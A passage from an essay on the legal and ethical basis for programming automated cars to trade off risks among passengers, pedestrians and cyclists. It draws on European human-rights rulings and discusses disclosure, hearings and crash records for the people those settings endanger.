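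Kirchmair finds some support in a case about the Moscow theatre siege of 2002, in which Russian forces pumped gas into a building to overcome armed hostage-takers. The gas killed many hostages. The European Court of Human Rights held that the decision to use it did not itself violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. But the siege differs from a case where a car swerves into a pedestrian, because the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered, as Kirchmair acknowledges.

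Most German legal scholars reject offsetting one life against another because the constitution guarantees dignity. The Austrian scholar Iris Eisenberger also opposes programming a car to kill the smallest number of people, relying partly on article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Kirchmair answers that the convention does not explicitly contain Germany's guarantee of dignity, so other European countries need not follow Germany. He also notes that the law already distinguishes between killing one person and killing many, for example by punishing murder and genocide differently. This distinction shows that the law treats more deaths as worse, but not that the state may cause one death to prevent several.

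The 2006 ruling contains a stronger objection, because the court recognised a duty to protect the people on the ground and still held that it did not justify shooting down a hijacked plane with passengers aboard. Kirchmair's argument therefore depends on the differences between cars and hijacked planes. His appeal to a shared hazard works well for a rule that lowers everyone's risk, but it does not justify rule B to people who only ever cycle, even though the risk to each of them is small.

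### What people at risk could demand

Even a legislature with a good claim to decide should make its rule known to the people it endangers, and current European law does little to inform them. Under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer defines the criteria for how much remaining risk is acceptable, taking account of accident data and careful human driving. It must give the operating manual to the approval authority, the owner and the operators, among others, but need not give it to pedestrians.

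Manufacturers could publish their weights, but a weight is hard to interpret without the rest of the formula. A cyclist who learns that her risk gets full weight does not know whether a maximin term or a penalty for delay will put her in danger. She would learn more from the estimated risk to cyclists, pedestrians and passengers under the chosen setting and the main alternatives. Publishing exact thresholds might also help people exploit the cars, for instance by stepping into the road whenever they know a car will stop. A regulator could keep those details confidential and publish the risks to each group.

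An "end-to-end" system, which uses a single AI model for everything from perception to choosing what to do, has no explicit weights to publish. In a paper for a UN working group in October 2026, Japan raised concerns that such a system's decisions are opaque and that the cause of an accident is hard to trace. A manufacturer could still run the system through thousands of simulated scenarios and publish who gets hurt. This would show whether the system tends to favour its passengers, though the victim of a particular crash would still not know why the system acted as it did.

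People at risk could also demand reasons that address their own position. If the city adopts rule B, a cyclist can ask why it did not choose a rule that left her risk unchanged, and whether it will compensate her. If the city never answers, having had a vote does little to make up for that.

To challenge a setting before anyone is hurt, cyclists would need a hearing before the regulator approves it and access to the estimates for their group. After a crash, a victim's family would need the car's records. The European regulation requires the system to record when an emergency manoeuvre begins, when it detects a collision and the software version. Other European or national laws determine who can see these data. The records would show that the car swerved, but probably not which alternatives it rejected or how it scored them. To find that out, an independent investigator would have to run the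 same software on the recorded scene, then change the weight that the family disputes and see whether the car still hits Ben.
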